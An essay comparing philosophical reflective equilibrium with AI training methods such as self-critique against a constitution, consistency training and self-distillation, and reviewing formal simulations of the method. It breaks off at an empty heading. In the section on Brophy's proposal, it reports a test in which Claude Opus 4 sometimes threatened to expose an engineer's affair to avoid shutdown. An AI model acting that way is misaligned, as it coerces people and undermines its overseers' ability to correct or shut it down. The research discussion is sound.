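# Self-critique, consistency training and self-distillation as forms of reflective equilibrium in AI models

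## Reflective equilibrium and the training loops compared with it

Reflective equilibrium is a method for justifying beliefs by adjusting them to one another. A person starts from her judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that account for them, and revises both until they agree. The term also refers to the state in which the revising ends. Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955 as a way of justifying rules of logic. John Rawls named it and established it in ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels developed its more demanding form from 1979 onward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

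Developers of AI language models have arrived at training procedures that resemble reflective equilibrium. In one of them, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a list of written principles, rewrites it, and then learns from the rewritten version. The resemblance seems mostly accidental, since Brophy (2025) observed in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that few papers on alignment (the work of making AI systems act in line with human values) cite the philosophical method. Training of this kind might lead a model to coherent values, or it might amplify the model's own errors or narrow the range of moral answers it gives. The philosophical literature is some help in judging these possibilities, because philosophers have argued for fifty years about what the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments can achieve.

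### A judgment revised

Rawls started only from considered judgments, which a person holds with confidence and makes when she knows the relevant facts, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* disputes the confidence requirement, arguing that many tentative judgments may together outweigh one firm conviction and so should not be excluded at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality. Counting only confident judgments would exclude that pull.

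The adjusting is easiest to see in a real change of mind. *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium* (Rechnitzer, 2022) reconstructs one by Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 2008 article on runaway trolleys reversed a verdict she had long held. Thomson began with four judgments. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. The driver of a runaway trolley heading for five workmen must steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one. If the trolley has no driver, a bystander may throw a switch to turn it onto the side track. And a bystander on a footbridge must not push a large man onto the track, even to save the five.

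Thomson proposed two principles to explain this pattern: a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing one, and must not kill five if he can kill one instead. The driver would kill the five by staying on course, so he must turn. The judge and the man on the footbridge would only let five people die, so they must not kill one to save them. The bystander at the switch is in the same position as these two, because he lets five die if he does nothing and kills the workman on the side track if he throws the switch. The first principle therefore forbids him to throw it, but Thomson judged that he may.

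Thomson could have given up the principle, as she had in a 1985 paper. But that leaves the verdicts on the judge and the footbridge unexplained, and by 2008 she found the existing solutions unsatisfactory, apparently including her own. She could also have immediately dropped the verdict that conflicted with the principle, but Rechnitzer thinks this would have been illegitimate at such an early stage. Thomson was sure of the verdict and believed that most people shared it, and wanting to remove an inconsistency is not in itself a reason to think that the verdict, rather than the principle, is wrong.

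So Thomson looked at more cases. Suppose the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself, but would rather not die. Thomson judged that he may not turn it onto the workman instead, since he would be making someone else die for a good deed that he is unwilling to die for himself. If the third option is removed, a bystander who would have refused it still may not turn the trolley onto the workman. That leaves the altruist, who would have died for the five but has no way of doing so. Thomson reasoned that nobody has to give up his life for five others, so the workman does not have to consent, and the altruist must not take a life that the workman does not owe. If neither the selfish bystander nor the altruistic one may turn the trolley, it is hard to see which bystander could. Thomson therefore withdrew her original verdict and kept the principle.

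Rechnitzer breaks this process into two alternating steps. In one, the deliberator holds her judgments constant and adjusts the principles to fit them better and to gain virtues such as simplicity. In the other, she holds the principles constant and adjusts her judgments, while respecting her initial judgments. She stops when neither step brings any improvement.

A person can follow the method of reflective equilibrium faithfully and stop without reaching equilibrium. On Rechnitzer's account, a position is in equilibrium only if it meets six conditions. The judgments and principles must agree, and the principles must support the judgments. The person must have a plausible reason for every starting judgment she abandoned. At least some of her final judgments must be credible independently of the process. The principles must have theoretical virtues such as scope and simplicity. Background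 theories must support the whole, and no available rival may be more plausible. Rechnitzer concludes that Thomson's reversal is defensible by these standards and that her final position is consistent but falls short of equilibrium, partly because in 2008 she did not explore giving up the principle instead.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Thomson's argument relies mostly on cases and rules about those cases. Someone who brings only her judgments about cases and her rules into agreement, making small changes to either, reaches what Rawls called a narrow reflective equilibrium. In a wide one, she has also considered a broad range of rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and her view fits with what she believes about people, society and the world. Daniels described the result as coherence among three sets of beliefs: considered judgments, moral principles and background theories.

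The difference matters for the trolley problem. Thomson's argument assumes that killing and letting die are clearly distinct, and a wide equilibrium would have to include a theory that supports this. It would also have to account for the psychology behind people's reactions to the footbridge case. Peter Singer has argued that people recoil from pushing the man because humans could kill at close range throughout their evolution, whereas throwing a switch is new, and that this history has no moral significance. Anyone he persuades will trust the footbridge verdict less. The principle used to reject the bystander's claim then loses part of its support, so the question is open again.

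Daniels thought that only the wide form could justify anything. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he takes up Rawls's comparison with grammar. A linguist can derive rules from a native speaker's sense of which sentences sound right, and nobody asks whether the speaker ought to have the grammar those rules describe. People do ask this about moral principles, because a utilitarian and a libertarian may each have a tidy narrow equilibrium and still disagree about justice. Daniels added an independence constraint, which requires background theories to have some support that does not come from the judgments in dispute. Without it, the wide equilibrium would only restate the narrow one.

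### Three training loops

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters. Developers first set these by pretraining the model on enormous amounts of text, much of it biased or false, and then adjust them by fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples or scores. In the most familiar kind of fine-tuning, people rank the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more probable. The training loops that resemble reflective equilibrium replace the human examples or rankings with the model's own output.

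In a self-critique loop, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a constitution (a list of written principles), then learns from the revisions or from its own rankings of answers. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, whose principles draw on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If the constitution contained Thomson's rule against killing one to save five, and the model drafted an answer permitting the bystander to throw the switch, the model would identify the conflict and revise the answer to forbid the act. Fine-tuning would then make it more likely to forbid the act in its first draft.

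In consistency training, developers choose sets of questions whose answers ought to match, such as one dilemma in two wordings, or a general claim and a case that falls under it. They don't need a list of principles. When the answers disagree, the model is trained to make them agree, using a target derived from its own answers. For example, a model that excused a bystander in one wording of a dilemma and condemned him in another would end up giving the same verdict in both. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related family of methods that search for answers that predict one another well, and treats reflective equilibrium as a philosophical description of where such a search could end.

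A model answers differently when its prompt contains extra guidance, such as a set of principles or worked examples. In self-distillation, developers record the model's answers with the guidance and train the same model to produce them without it. The model with the guidance is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. In recursive self-distillation, each student becomes the teacher for the next round, so whatever one round adds or loses carries over to later rounds.

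### Revision in one direction

The table sets the plain form of each loop beside the method. Designers can add filters and checks to any of them.

| | Reflective equilibrium | Self-critique loop | Consistency training | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Candidate rules that would explain the judgments | The constitution | None in writing, only a rule about which answers should match | The extra guidance, where it contains principles |
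| Judgments | Considered judgments | Draft answers, critiques, rankings | Answers to related questions | Answers given with the guidance |
| Background theories | Theories with support of their own | What the model absorbed in pretraining | What the model absorbed in pretraining | The same, plus any facts in the guidance |
| What the process revises | All three | The answers | The answers | The answers given without guidance |
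| Filter for unreliable judgments | Yes, in Rawls's version | The model's own critique | None built in | None built in |
| New considerations | At any time | Through new prompts, or when people rewrite the constitution | Through new questions | Through new guidance |

The most important difference, in the row on revision, is that a self-critique loop performs only one of Rechnitzer's two steps. It adjusts judgments while holding principles constant. Had Thomson worked this way, she would have dropped her verdict on the bystander in the first round, because a rule on her list excluded it, and she would never have considered the altruist. She would have reached the same final verdict without a reason for it. If the rule had been a bad one, the loop would still have changed her judgments to fit it. To prevent this, Rechnitzer requires a reason for abandoning any judgment. Otherwise, anyone could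 adopt a very simple principle and discard whatever conflicts with it.

Self-distillation is also one-way when the guidance consists of principles, because the answers move towards the guidance and never change it. Consistency training is harder to classify, because it has no principles to hold fixed and the answers are revised in light of one another. It most resembles a variant of reflective equilibrium that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in the index of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, in which judgments at every level of generality are in line "on due reflection". Training can bring answers into line, but it doesn't necessarily supply the reflection, because a mismatch between two answers does not by itself show which one should be kept.

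Brophy describes the critic in Constitutional AI as a separate model that operates independently of the one it evaluates. But if the two models learned from much the same text, a prejudice in that text can shape both the draft and the critique. Daniels's independence constraint then fails, even though one model appears to be checking the other.

Newer work allows the principles to change after training, but revision is still not mutual. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) criticizes most alignment techniques for fixing the principles at training time. It proposes training a model to reason about conformity to principles in general, so that whoever deploys it can supply a new constitution at the time of use. According to the paper, the trained model conforms substantively to principles it has not met before and resists constitutions written to trick it into harmful answers. The model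 can therefore resist a principle, but its judgments still do not amend the constitution, which the deployer rather than the developer now has the power to revise.

### Two proposals that start from Rawls

Brophy's paper develops the parallel most fully. He argues that wide reflective equilibrium describes current training better than deduction from axioms or pattern-learning from data does. He maps pretraining text to raw moral intuitions, human rankings to considered judgments (because curation has filtered them), and the model's acquired dispositions to moral principles. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, corresponds to the search for counterexamples. His main example is from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, in which the model sometimes threatened to expose an engineer's affair when it faced shutdown in a fictional scenario. Brophy reads this as a disequilibrium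 between the norms the developers had supplied and the judgments the model produced in the test.

Brophy's mapping is somewhat unstable because it lists the constitution under both moral principles and background theories, which have different requirements. A principle must be revised when enough firm judgments conflict with it, but Brophy concedes that constitutions as developers now use them may not be. A background theory must have independent support, but he concedes that for the model, a constitution is a set of instructions from its designers. If the principles are instead the model's dispositions, training does revise them, but nobody has formulated them, so nobody can examine them as Thomson examined hers.

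Brophy's case for improvement is stronger, because he proposes ways to close these gaps. He argues that conflicts found in use or in red teaming should be able to force a change in the constitution itself. He suggests keeping a running score of the coherence between a model's moral judgments, its stated principles and wider ethical theories. Software that detects contradictions between sentences could help compute it, and persistent incoherence would trigger a review of the constitution under human oversight. He also suggests having models with different moral outlooks deliberate with one another, and drafting several constitutions for different cultures. He warns that a coherence score can oversimplify a subtle theory and reward superficial agreement.

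He makes a more ambitious claim that alignment could inherit the justification philosophers attach to the method. But he also says that a model's outputs are not beliefs, that its parameters are not commitments it endorses, and that the designers do the real reflecting. Any justification the process confers would then belong to the designers' position on how the model should behave. That justification would be worth having, but it would not show that the model had reached any position through its own reflection.

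The earlier *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2023) builds on Rawls to propose an engineering method, "equilibrium alignment", that combines two sources of values. The top-down source is a set of widely accepted ethical principles v₁ to vₖ. Training optimises P(y | x, v₁, …, vₖ), the probability of an answer y to a prompt x given those principles. The bottom-up source is users' feedback, from which the model infers the implicit value v′ that best accounts for how people judge its answers. The inferred value lets the model adapt to a culture or a situation, while the principles keep prejudices in user data from dominating.

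This has two directions of influence, which a self-critique loop lacks, but one is stronger than the other. Yi and colleagues give the universal principles high priority and compare them to Asimov's laws of robotics, whereas Rawls treated even his firmest convictions as provisional. They also give no rule for deciding which should yield when v′ and the principles conflict, which is the most important case. They observe that a model may give the textbook answer to a moral question and then violate the same value while writing or analysing something else. This makes it unclear, in any comparison of this sort, which of a model's outputs should count as its judgments. Both papers make conceptual arguments. Neither Brophy nor Yi and colleagues trained a model in the way they recommend, so their proposals remain untested.

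### Three senses of convergence

People who hope a training loop will lead to good values often say it will converge. "Converge" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A loop may converge in the sense that further rounds change nothing. This is Rechnitzer's stopping rule, and Thomson's final position shows how little it guarantees. The guarantee is even weaker for a model, because training can settle when the critic stops finding faults, either because the answers have become good or because the critic cannot detect their faults.

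A training loop may converge in the sense that different starting points lead to the same end. Philosophers have mostly lost confidence that reflective equilibrium converges in this way. In 1971 Rawls seemed to expect that everyone might reach a shared equilibrium containing his theory of justice. By *Political Liberalism* (1993) he had given this up, because he thought free people reasoning about hard questions from different experience would go on disagreeing. He looked instead for agreement on a political core that each person could endorse for their own reasons. Even one person may reach different equilibria, depending on the judgments they start with and the order in which considerations occur to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which professional philosophers' verdicts shifted with the order and framing of cases, and reflection did not reduce the effect.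 A similar test for a training loop would vary the model, the wording of the constitution or the order of the training examples and compare the results.

Finally, a loop may converge on the correct answer, or at least on one that some standard outside the loop supports. Coherence alone cannot establish this because bad starting judgments can yield a bad equilibrium, as critics of Rawls have long objected. Agreement reached from different starting points is evidence only to the extent that those starting points are independent. Models pretrained on the same text may agree because they share its errors.

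T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, holds that two conflicting equilibria may be equally justified, which he regards as pluralism, not relativism. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could help people carry out a computational version of wide equilibrium by comparing principles and generating counterexamples. It also warns that one moderate answer from a model can hide several clusters of human judgment based on incompatible values. On such questions, a training loop that brings every starting point to the same answer may have removed views that were equally justified.

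## Philosophers' formal models and simulations

In most descriptions of reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts her principles and judgments to each other, but the descriptions don't specify how much added simplicity justifies abandoning a judgment. Critics and defenders can therefore each imagine the outcome they expect. In the last few years, some philosophers have turned the method into a computer program and run it many thousands of times. Their simulated reasoners handle bare sentences with no moral content, so the results are about how mutual adjustment works rather than about ethics. But much of the dispute is about how the adjustment works, and a program lets philosophers check each sense of convergence separately.

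### The method as a formula

Much of this work relies on the model in Beisbart, Betz and Brun's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). In this model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the logical relations between them. A reasoner's position has two parts. Her commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict indirectly. Her theory, T, is a fully consistent set of sentences from the same list that serve as her principles.

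Three scores measure how good a position is. Account (A) is high when the consequences of the theory match the commitments. Systematicity (S) is high when a few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness (F) is high when the commitments preserve the ones she started with, C₀. The achievement function adds the scores up, with weights that sum to one:

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

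Each score has the form 1 − x², so a first small flaw lowers it only slightly and further flaws lower it more. For account, x is the sum of penalties divided by the number of sentences in the topic, not counting negations. The penalty is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the reasoner has no view. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from the theory, including the principles themselves. For faithfulness, x is the share of the topic's sentences on which the reasoner has dropped or denied an initial commitment. Adding new commitments does not lower the faithfulness score.

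The reasoner first holds her commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest Z. She then holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats both steps until neither changes anything, breaking ties at random. Beisbart and colleagues call the stopping point a fixed point. They distinguish it from a global optimum, which has the highest Z of all possible positions, and from a full equilibrium, which is a global optimum whose commitments are exactly the consequences of its theory.

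Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, applies the model to a fragment of Thomson's trolley problem. The reasoner begins with Thomson's original verdicts on the judge, the bystander at the switch and the footbridge. The fourth sentence in the topic is Thomson's principle against killing one to save five, which implies the first and third verdicts and contradicts the second. Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The formula then gives these scores for three of the theories she could choose first:

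| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principle alone | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| The three verdicts, listed as principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| The bystander verdict alone | 0.669 | 1 | 1 | 0.818 |

She adopts the principle. In the second step, she could accept it and keep the bystander verdict, which gives a Z of 0.966, or reverse the verdict, which gives 0.994. She reverses the verdict, and nothing changes after that. Freivogel confirms that this is a full equilibrium.

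The simulated reasoner reaches the same conclusion as Thomson, but without thinking about the altruist or the selfish bystander. It gives up the verdict because one principle is tidier than three verdicts. Rechnitzer considered this illegitimate as a first response to a conflict, and the formula has no term for the kind of reason she thought Thomson needed.

The result also depends on the weights. In his dissertation, *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel (2023) selects several promising settings, including 0.70 for account, 0.20 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. With these weights, the three listed verdicts score 0.946 and the principle scores 0.926. The reasoner therefore adopts her verdicts as her theory, adds the denial of the principle to her commitments, and stops at a score of 0.950. She would score 0.994 with the principle as her theory and commitments to match. She cannot get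 there because each step changes only her theory or her commitments, and changing either alone would lower her score.

### Settling short of equilibrium

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops. The topic is finite, so there are finitely many positions, and each step that changes the position raises Z. The reasoner can never return to a position she has left, so she must eventually run out of new ones. The proof doesn't depend on what the sentences are about or whether they are true. A training loop that steadily improves a fixed score will tend to level off for a similar reason, whatever the score rewards.

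Beisbart and colleagues used simulations to test how often the stopping point is also an equilibrium. They took a topic of seven sentences with two rival principles and drew 500 random sets of initial commitments. The process reached a global optimum in 95% of cases, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria. When they kept four chosen starting points and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%. Multiplying the shares gives a full equilibrium in roughly 71% of runs in the first test and 57% in the second.

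Freivogel's dissertation reports a much larger test with less favourable results. He randomly generated ten logical structures, with 100 sets of initial commitments for each, and ran every combination under 276 different weightings. These 276,000 set-ups led to 674,297 fixed points, because he followed every branch that a tie could produce. Only 11.5% of the fixed points were full equilibria. The weights probably explain much of the drop. Where account weighed more than faithfulness, 74% of the globally optimal fixed points were full equilibria on average, compared with 13% otherwise. A reasoner who cares more about keeping her old judgments than about fitting them to a theory will usually stop before the judgments and the theory fully agree.

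The shares also declined slightly as Freivogel enlarged the topic from six sentences to nine, and real moral views involve far more. He suggests that a perfectly wide equilibrium may be an unattainable ideal, as defenders of the method tend to accept.

### Different starting points

Freivogel's article tests whether pairs of reasoners who face the same topic with different initial commitments end up in the same place. He generated 13,000 structures of seven sentences, with two starting points for each. He chose weights that tend to produce full equilibria and counted only the runs that reached one, arguing that anyone who stops short can still improve. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to a full equilibrium.

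Even a single reasoner can reach different equilibria from the same starting point, depending on how ties are broken. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 10,440 (77%) led to exactly one, and the rest could lead to several. In 2,444 pairs, each reasoner could reach only one equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) it was the same one. Freivogel considers this respectable for randomly generated material, but doubts that any plausible extra constraint would guarantee a unique result in real cases, which have more sentences and more ties.

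He then looks for weaker kinds of agreement. Two positions are compatible if one person could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this increase came from removing self-contradictions rather than from reasoners moving closer together. Many of the random starting positions contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with every other position, whereas every full equilibrium is consistent. A second measure, which counts agreement sentence by sentence, rose only slightly.

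Adjustment also created conflicts in 17% of the cases where the starting points were compatible. Freivogel traces this to situations in which any theory covering both reasoners' commitments would be unwieldy. Each reasoner chooses a tidier theory that suits her own commitments, and these theories are incompatible.

Freivogel attributes most of the gain in agreement to systematicity, the demand for few principles with many consequences. This demand eliminates most candidate theories, so the reasoners have few to choose from. Further runs support his explanation, since raising the weight on systematicity produced more compatible endpoints and lowering it produced fewer. The reasoners therefore agree largely because they share a preference for systematic theories, and they would agree just as often if those theories were false.

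Critics have also complained that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. Freivogel tested this by starting from every possible set of commitments in 30 structures. With seven sentences, each of which a reasoner can accept, reject or leave open, there are 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 non-empty sets. In the median structure, 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but only 22 different equilibria were reached. The method therefore discards the great majority of positions. But in all 30 structures, a reasoner with suitable starting commitments could reach an equilibrium that included any given sentence, or one that included its negation.

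Freivogel does not think this damages the method. People who discover that others have reached opposite equilibria have a new reason to reconsider, whereas his reasoners never meet. That is a fair point about people, but it relies on later discussion, rather than the method, to resolve the disagreement. The fall from 870 starting points to 22 endpoints also has a drawback, because it removes most of the variety without any information about which of the lost positions were mistaken.

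### Ten reasoners, one method

Freivogel's reasoners see the whole topic at once, but the reasoners modelled in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) meet cases one at a time, as philosophers usually do. Each case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions about its features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features on which another case can differ from the central case and still be covered. With YYYY as the central case and a tolerance of 0.25, the principle covers YYYY and the four strings that differ from it in one place.

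The reasoner has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some of the cases. When an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the tolerance or move the centre. Baumgaertner and Lassiter deliberately made equilibrium easy to reach. A reasoner never reopens a case she has decided, and when she returns to a case she postponed, she no longer has an intuition about it. Every reasoner is therefore certain to end with a principle that fits all her verdicts.

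A community of ten such reasoners rarely ended with the same equilibrium. When they started from different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. When they all started from the same principle, they agreed more, but they diverged further as they had intuitions about a larger share of cases. One might expect the opposite, since intuitions are supposed to be the evidence. In the model, each intuition that conflicts with a principle forces a choice, and people can reasonably choose differently.

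One such choice can lead two reasoners with the same principle and the same intuition to disagree. Suppose both hold a principle centred on YYYN with a tolerance of 0.25, and both feel that they should accept NYYY, which differs from the centre in two places. Moving the centre to either NYYN or YYYY would cover the new case. A reasoner who moves it to NYYN will later reject YYNY, while one who moves it to YYYY will accept it.

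The ten reasoners did tend to reach few different equilibria when they shared a starting principle, habits for resolving conflicts, a ranking of features, the proportion of cases they had intuitions about and the order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would share so much. They also tried giving the intuitions a pattern, so that a reasoner would find a case intuitively acceptable only if it had a certain feature. This helped the reasoners converge, but only when they had intuitions about no more than about a tenth of the cases.

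Adjusting only the tolerance was the safest habit, because there are fewer ways to do that than to move the centre. But a reasoner who starts with a low tolerance and meets a run of cases she wants to reject can narrow her principle until it covers nothing, not even its own central case. A group of such reasoners may agree perfectly and still have no useful moral view.

Critics of reflective equilibrium, such as Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, had blamed a lack of convergence on different starting points. Baumgaertner and Lassiter show that the choices reasoners make along the way can be enough to prevent convergence. Their model probably exaggerates the problem, since its reasoners cannot correct an early verdict or talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that communication would bring the group together faster. Even so, the result affects how to interpret agreement between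 AI models. Copies of one model that see the same examples in the same order, and resolve conflicts in the same way, satisfy most of the conditions that Baumgaertner and Lassiter thought implausible for people. If such copies agree after training, these shared conditions may fully explain their agreement.

### Bad starting judgments

The oldest objection to reflective equilibrium concerns its inputs. In 1974 Peter Singer argued that many of our particular moral judgments probably come from discarded religious systems, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive, and he saw no reason to test a moral theory against them. Richard Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making judgments coherent does not give them credibility if they had none to begin with, so someone who starts with prejudices will end with coherent prejudices. *A Phenomenal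 Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* (Ellis and McBrayer, 2019) calls this the "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection.

Simulations can test the claim that reflective equilibrium is too conservative to change a person's view very much. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel compared a formal model of the method with two crude procedures that make minimal changes. One finds the smallest set of axioms behind the initial commitments and accepts whatever follows from them. The other leaves the commitments alone if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. He ran 11,250 set-ups and measured how far each procedure moved from the starting point, how much inconsistency it left and how simple the result was.

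The answer depended on the weights. With some, the model stayed closer to its starting point than the first crude procedure and preserved more inconsistency than the second, but with others it did better on both counts. The weights that did better generally favored account and systematicity, and Freivogel concludes that the method is not too conservative if one takes these virtues seriously. This reasonably answers the first claim, but it also means that a reasoner with different priorities could follow the same rules and hardly change her mind.

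The second claim is that the changes will not be improvements. Inconsistency is the only fault that a program can detect among sentences without content, and a prejudice can be consistent. Beisbart and colleagues' examples show more clearly what the model does with a consistent prejudice. In their seven-sentence topic, principle s₁ implies s₃, s₄ and s₅ and the denial of s₆. The rival principle s₂ implies s₅, s₆ and s₇ and the denial of s₄. A reasoner who begins with s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅ has contradicted herself, because s₂ rules out s₄. The process resolves the contradiction by adopting s₁ and rejecting s₂.

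The process rejects s₂ because s₁ organises the other three judgments neatly. It would take the same steps if s₂ were the one sound judgment and s₃, s₄ and s₅ were three related prejudices. In another example, the reasoner begins with s₃, s₄, s₅, the denial of s₆, and s₇. Nothing in this set contradicts s₇, but s₁ does not imply it, so she loses it too. The faint pull towards equality felt by a person with far-right commitments is similarly isolated from everything else he believes, so a process that rewards fit will tend to remove it. The simulations support Brandt on this second claim.

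Defenders reply that the background theories in a wide equilibrium can discredit even a judgment that fits well with the other judgments. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, add that admitting doubtful judgments and assessing them during the process is better than excluding them at the start. They think critics focus too much on the starting conditions and overlook the holistic and social parts of the method.

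The formal model can represent part of this reply. Beisbart and colleagues suggest adding a background theory that the reasoner holds fixed and may not contradict. If such a theory rules out s₁ in the first example, and the initial commitments and weights stay the same, the formula now gives s₂ as the reasoner's only principle. She keeps the judgment she had rejected before and gives up s₃ and s₄, which she had kept, so one well-placed piece of background knowledge can undo several connected prejudices.

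However, the correction comes entirely from the background theory. The process will follow a false theory just as readily, and because the theory is fixed, no number of conflicting judgments can overturn it. So the reply succeeds where the background theories are reliable and meet Daniels's independence constraint, but none of these simulations tests whether real background theories do.

### Consistent authors, inconsistent majority

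Another peculiarity of a language model's starting judgments is that they come from many people. Gregor Betz, one of the three philosophers behind the formal model, studied this with Kyle Richardson in *Judgment Aggregation, Discursive Dilemma and Reflective Equilibrium* (2022). They trained small language models on text by simulated authors whose beliefs they had specified, so they could compare what a model came to accept with what each author believed.

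The problem they expected to find is known in the theory of voting as the discursive dilemma. Three authors hold views on p, on q, and on the compound claim "p and q":

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second author | Yes | No | No |
| Third author | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author is consistent. The second rejects "p and q" because she rejects q, and the third rejects it because he rejects p. But two of the three accept p, two accept q, and two reject "p and q", so anyone who adopts the majority view on each sentence will contradict herself.

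Betz and Richardson found that during pretraining their models roughly combined the judgments in their training texts in proportion to how often the texts asserted each sentence. In the example, a model would give p and q a probability of about two thirds each, and "p and q" one third. These probabilities are compatible. The contradiction appears only when someone takes the likelier answer for each sentence as the model's verdict. A model can therefore contradict itself even if every author it learned from was consistent, and adding more text of the same kind would not help.

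Betz and Richardson used a self-training procedure inspired by reflective equilibrium, in which the model continues to learn from text it has generated. They report that the procedure reduced the logical incoherence of the model's beliefs, corrected a general miscalibration in its confidence, and eventually let the model settle into a new state, which they regard as epistemically better than the old one. This result is early evidence that a language model can remove contradictions from its own judgments without new human labels.

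The example also shows that consistency alone does not determine which verdict to change. The model can restore consistency by changing one verdict in exactly three ways. It can accept "p and q" and agree with the first author, reject q and agree with the second, or reject p and agree with the third. Each choice overrules a two-to-one majority on one sentence, so counting votes cannot decide between them. If p and q were moral claims, each choice would adopt one author's outlook in full and drop the other two.

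The diagnosis probably carries over to moral values better than the remedy does. Text about morality comes from authors who disagree, many of whom are individually coherent. But in an artificial world of beliefs, the experimenter decides which sentences follow from which and can count the contradictions exactly, whereas people who disagree about morality often also disagree about whether two verdicts conflict. For example, a person who permits the bystander to throw the switch but forbids pushing the man contradicts herself only if the cases have no morally relevant difference, and neither logic nor a majority of authors can establish that.

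## Coherence as a mathematical training objective

Qiu and colleagues propose choosing the set of answers with the highest joint probability under a pretrained model. This rule would apply to cases like Betz and Richardson's three authors, where counting votes could not settle which author a model should agree with. Qiu and colleagues arrived at the rule while trying to explain why language models can become more accurate at tasks such as school mathematics by learning from their own answers, without human labels or outside checks. They argue that the pretrained model already contains the information, and that training it on its own answers extracts this information by making the answers fit one another. Their theory makes precise the hope that reflecting on one's own judgments improves them, and makes some of the weaknesses in that hope easy to calculate.

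### Scoring a whole set of answers

Take a list of questions and one answer to each. Coherence measures how well a prior model, usually a pretrained language model, predicts the whole set. The first answer counts by its probability, the second by its probability once the first is in the prompt, the third by its probability given the first two, and so on. The coherence χ of the set is the sum of the logarithms:

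χ(a₁, …, aₙ) = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

No probability exceeds 1, so coherence is never above zero, and values closer to zero are better. In exact probability theory, the sum equals the logarithm of the joint probability, so the order of the questions makes no difference. For a real language model this holds only approximately, because the order of examples in a prompt affects its output. Qiu and colleagues have no formal bound on the error.

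Coherence with its sign reversed is the number of bits needed to record the answers in a code built from the prior model. Answers that share a few patterns take fewer bits than unrelated or conflicting ones. This preference for short descriptions serves some of the same purpose as systematicity in Beisbart and colleagues' formula. But coherence has no list of principles. It also has no faithfulness score, so the answers a model gave at the start carry no weight of their own.

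Suppose a prior model has learned equally from the three authors and has learned which of their answers go together. It gives each author's full set of answers a probability of one third and the contradictory majority set a probability of zero. Coherence therefore rules out the contradictory set but leaves the other three tied at log₂(1/3), or about −1.58. If one author has written slightly more than the other two, her set has the highest coherence and supplies the answers for all three sentences.

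### Redrawing one answer at a time

Nobody can compare every possible set of answers. A hundred yes-or-no questions already allow more than 10³⁰ of them. Qiu and colleagues instead use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique that changes one item at a time:

1. Start with any answer to each question.
2. Choose one question at random and remove its answer.
3. Put all the other questions and answers in the prompt, and have the model compute a probability for each possible new answer.
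4. Raise these probabilities to a power β, rescale them to sum to one, and draw the new answer from the result.
5. Return to step 2.

If β is 1, the sampler draws the new answer from the model's own probabilities. A higher β favours likelier answers more strongly. Qiu and colleagues prove, using a textbook argument they don't claim is new, that in the long run the sampler visits each set with a frequency proportional to its joint probability raised to the power β. With a very high β, it spends nearly all its time on the most coherent set. The proof gives no limit on how long this takes, and they warn that a high β can make the sampler slow to explore.

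The procedure resembles deliberation in that every judgment can be revised repeatedly in light of all the others, whereas Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated reasoners never reopened a case. But the sampler, like Beisbart and colleagues' formula, does not require a reason for a change.

Qiu and colleagues also interpret debate between models this way. Two copies of a model argue for and against a claim and take turns revising their arguments in response to each other, which is the same procedure applied to two questions. The researchers describe the most coherent pair of arguments as a reflective equilibrium between the positions because each argument anticipates the other, but either side could still be right.

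### An illustration with two moral questions

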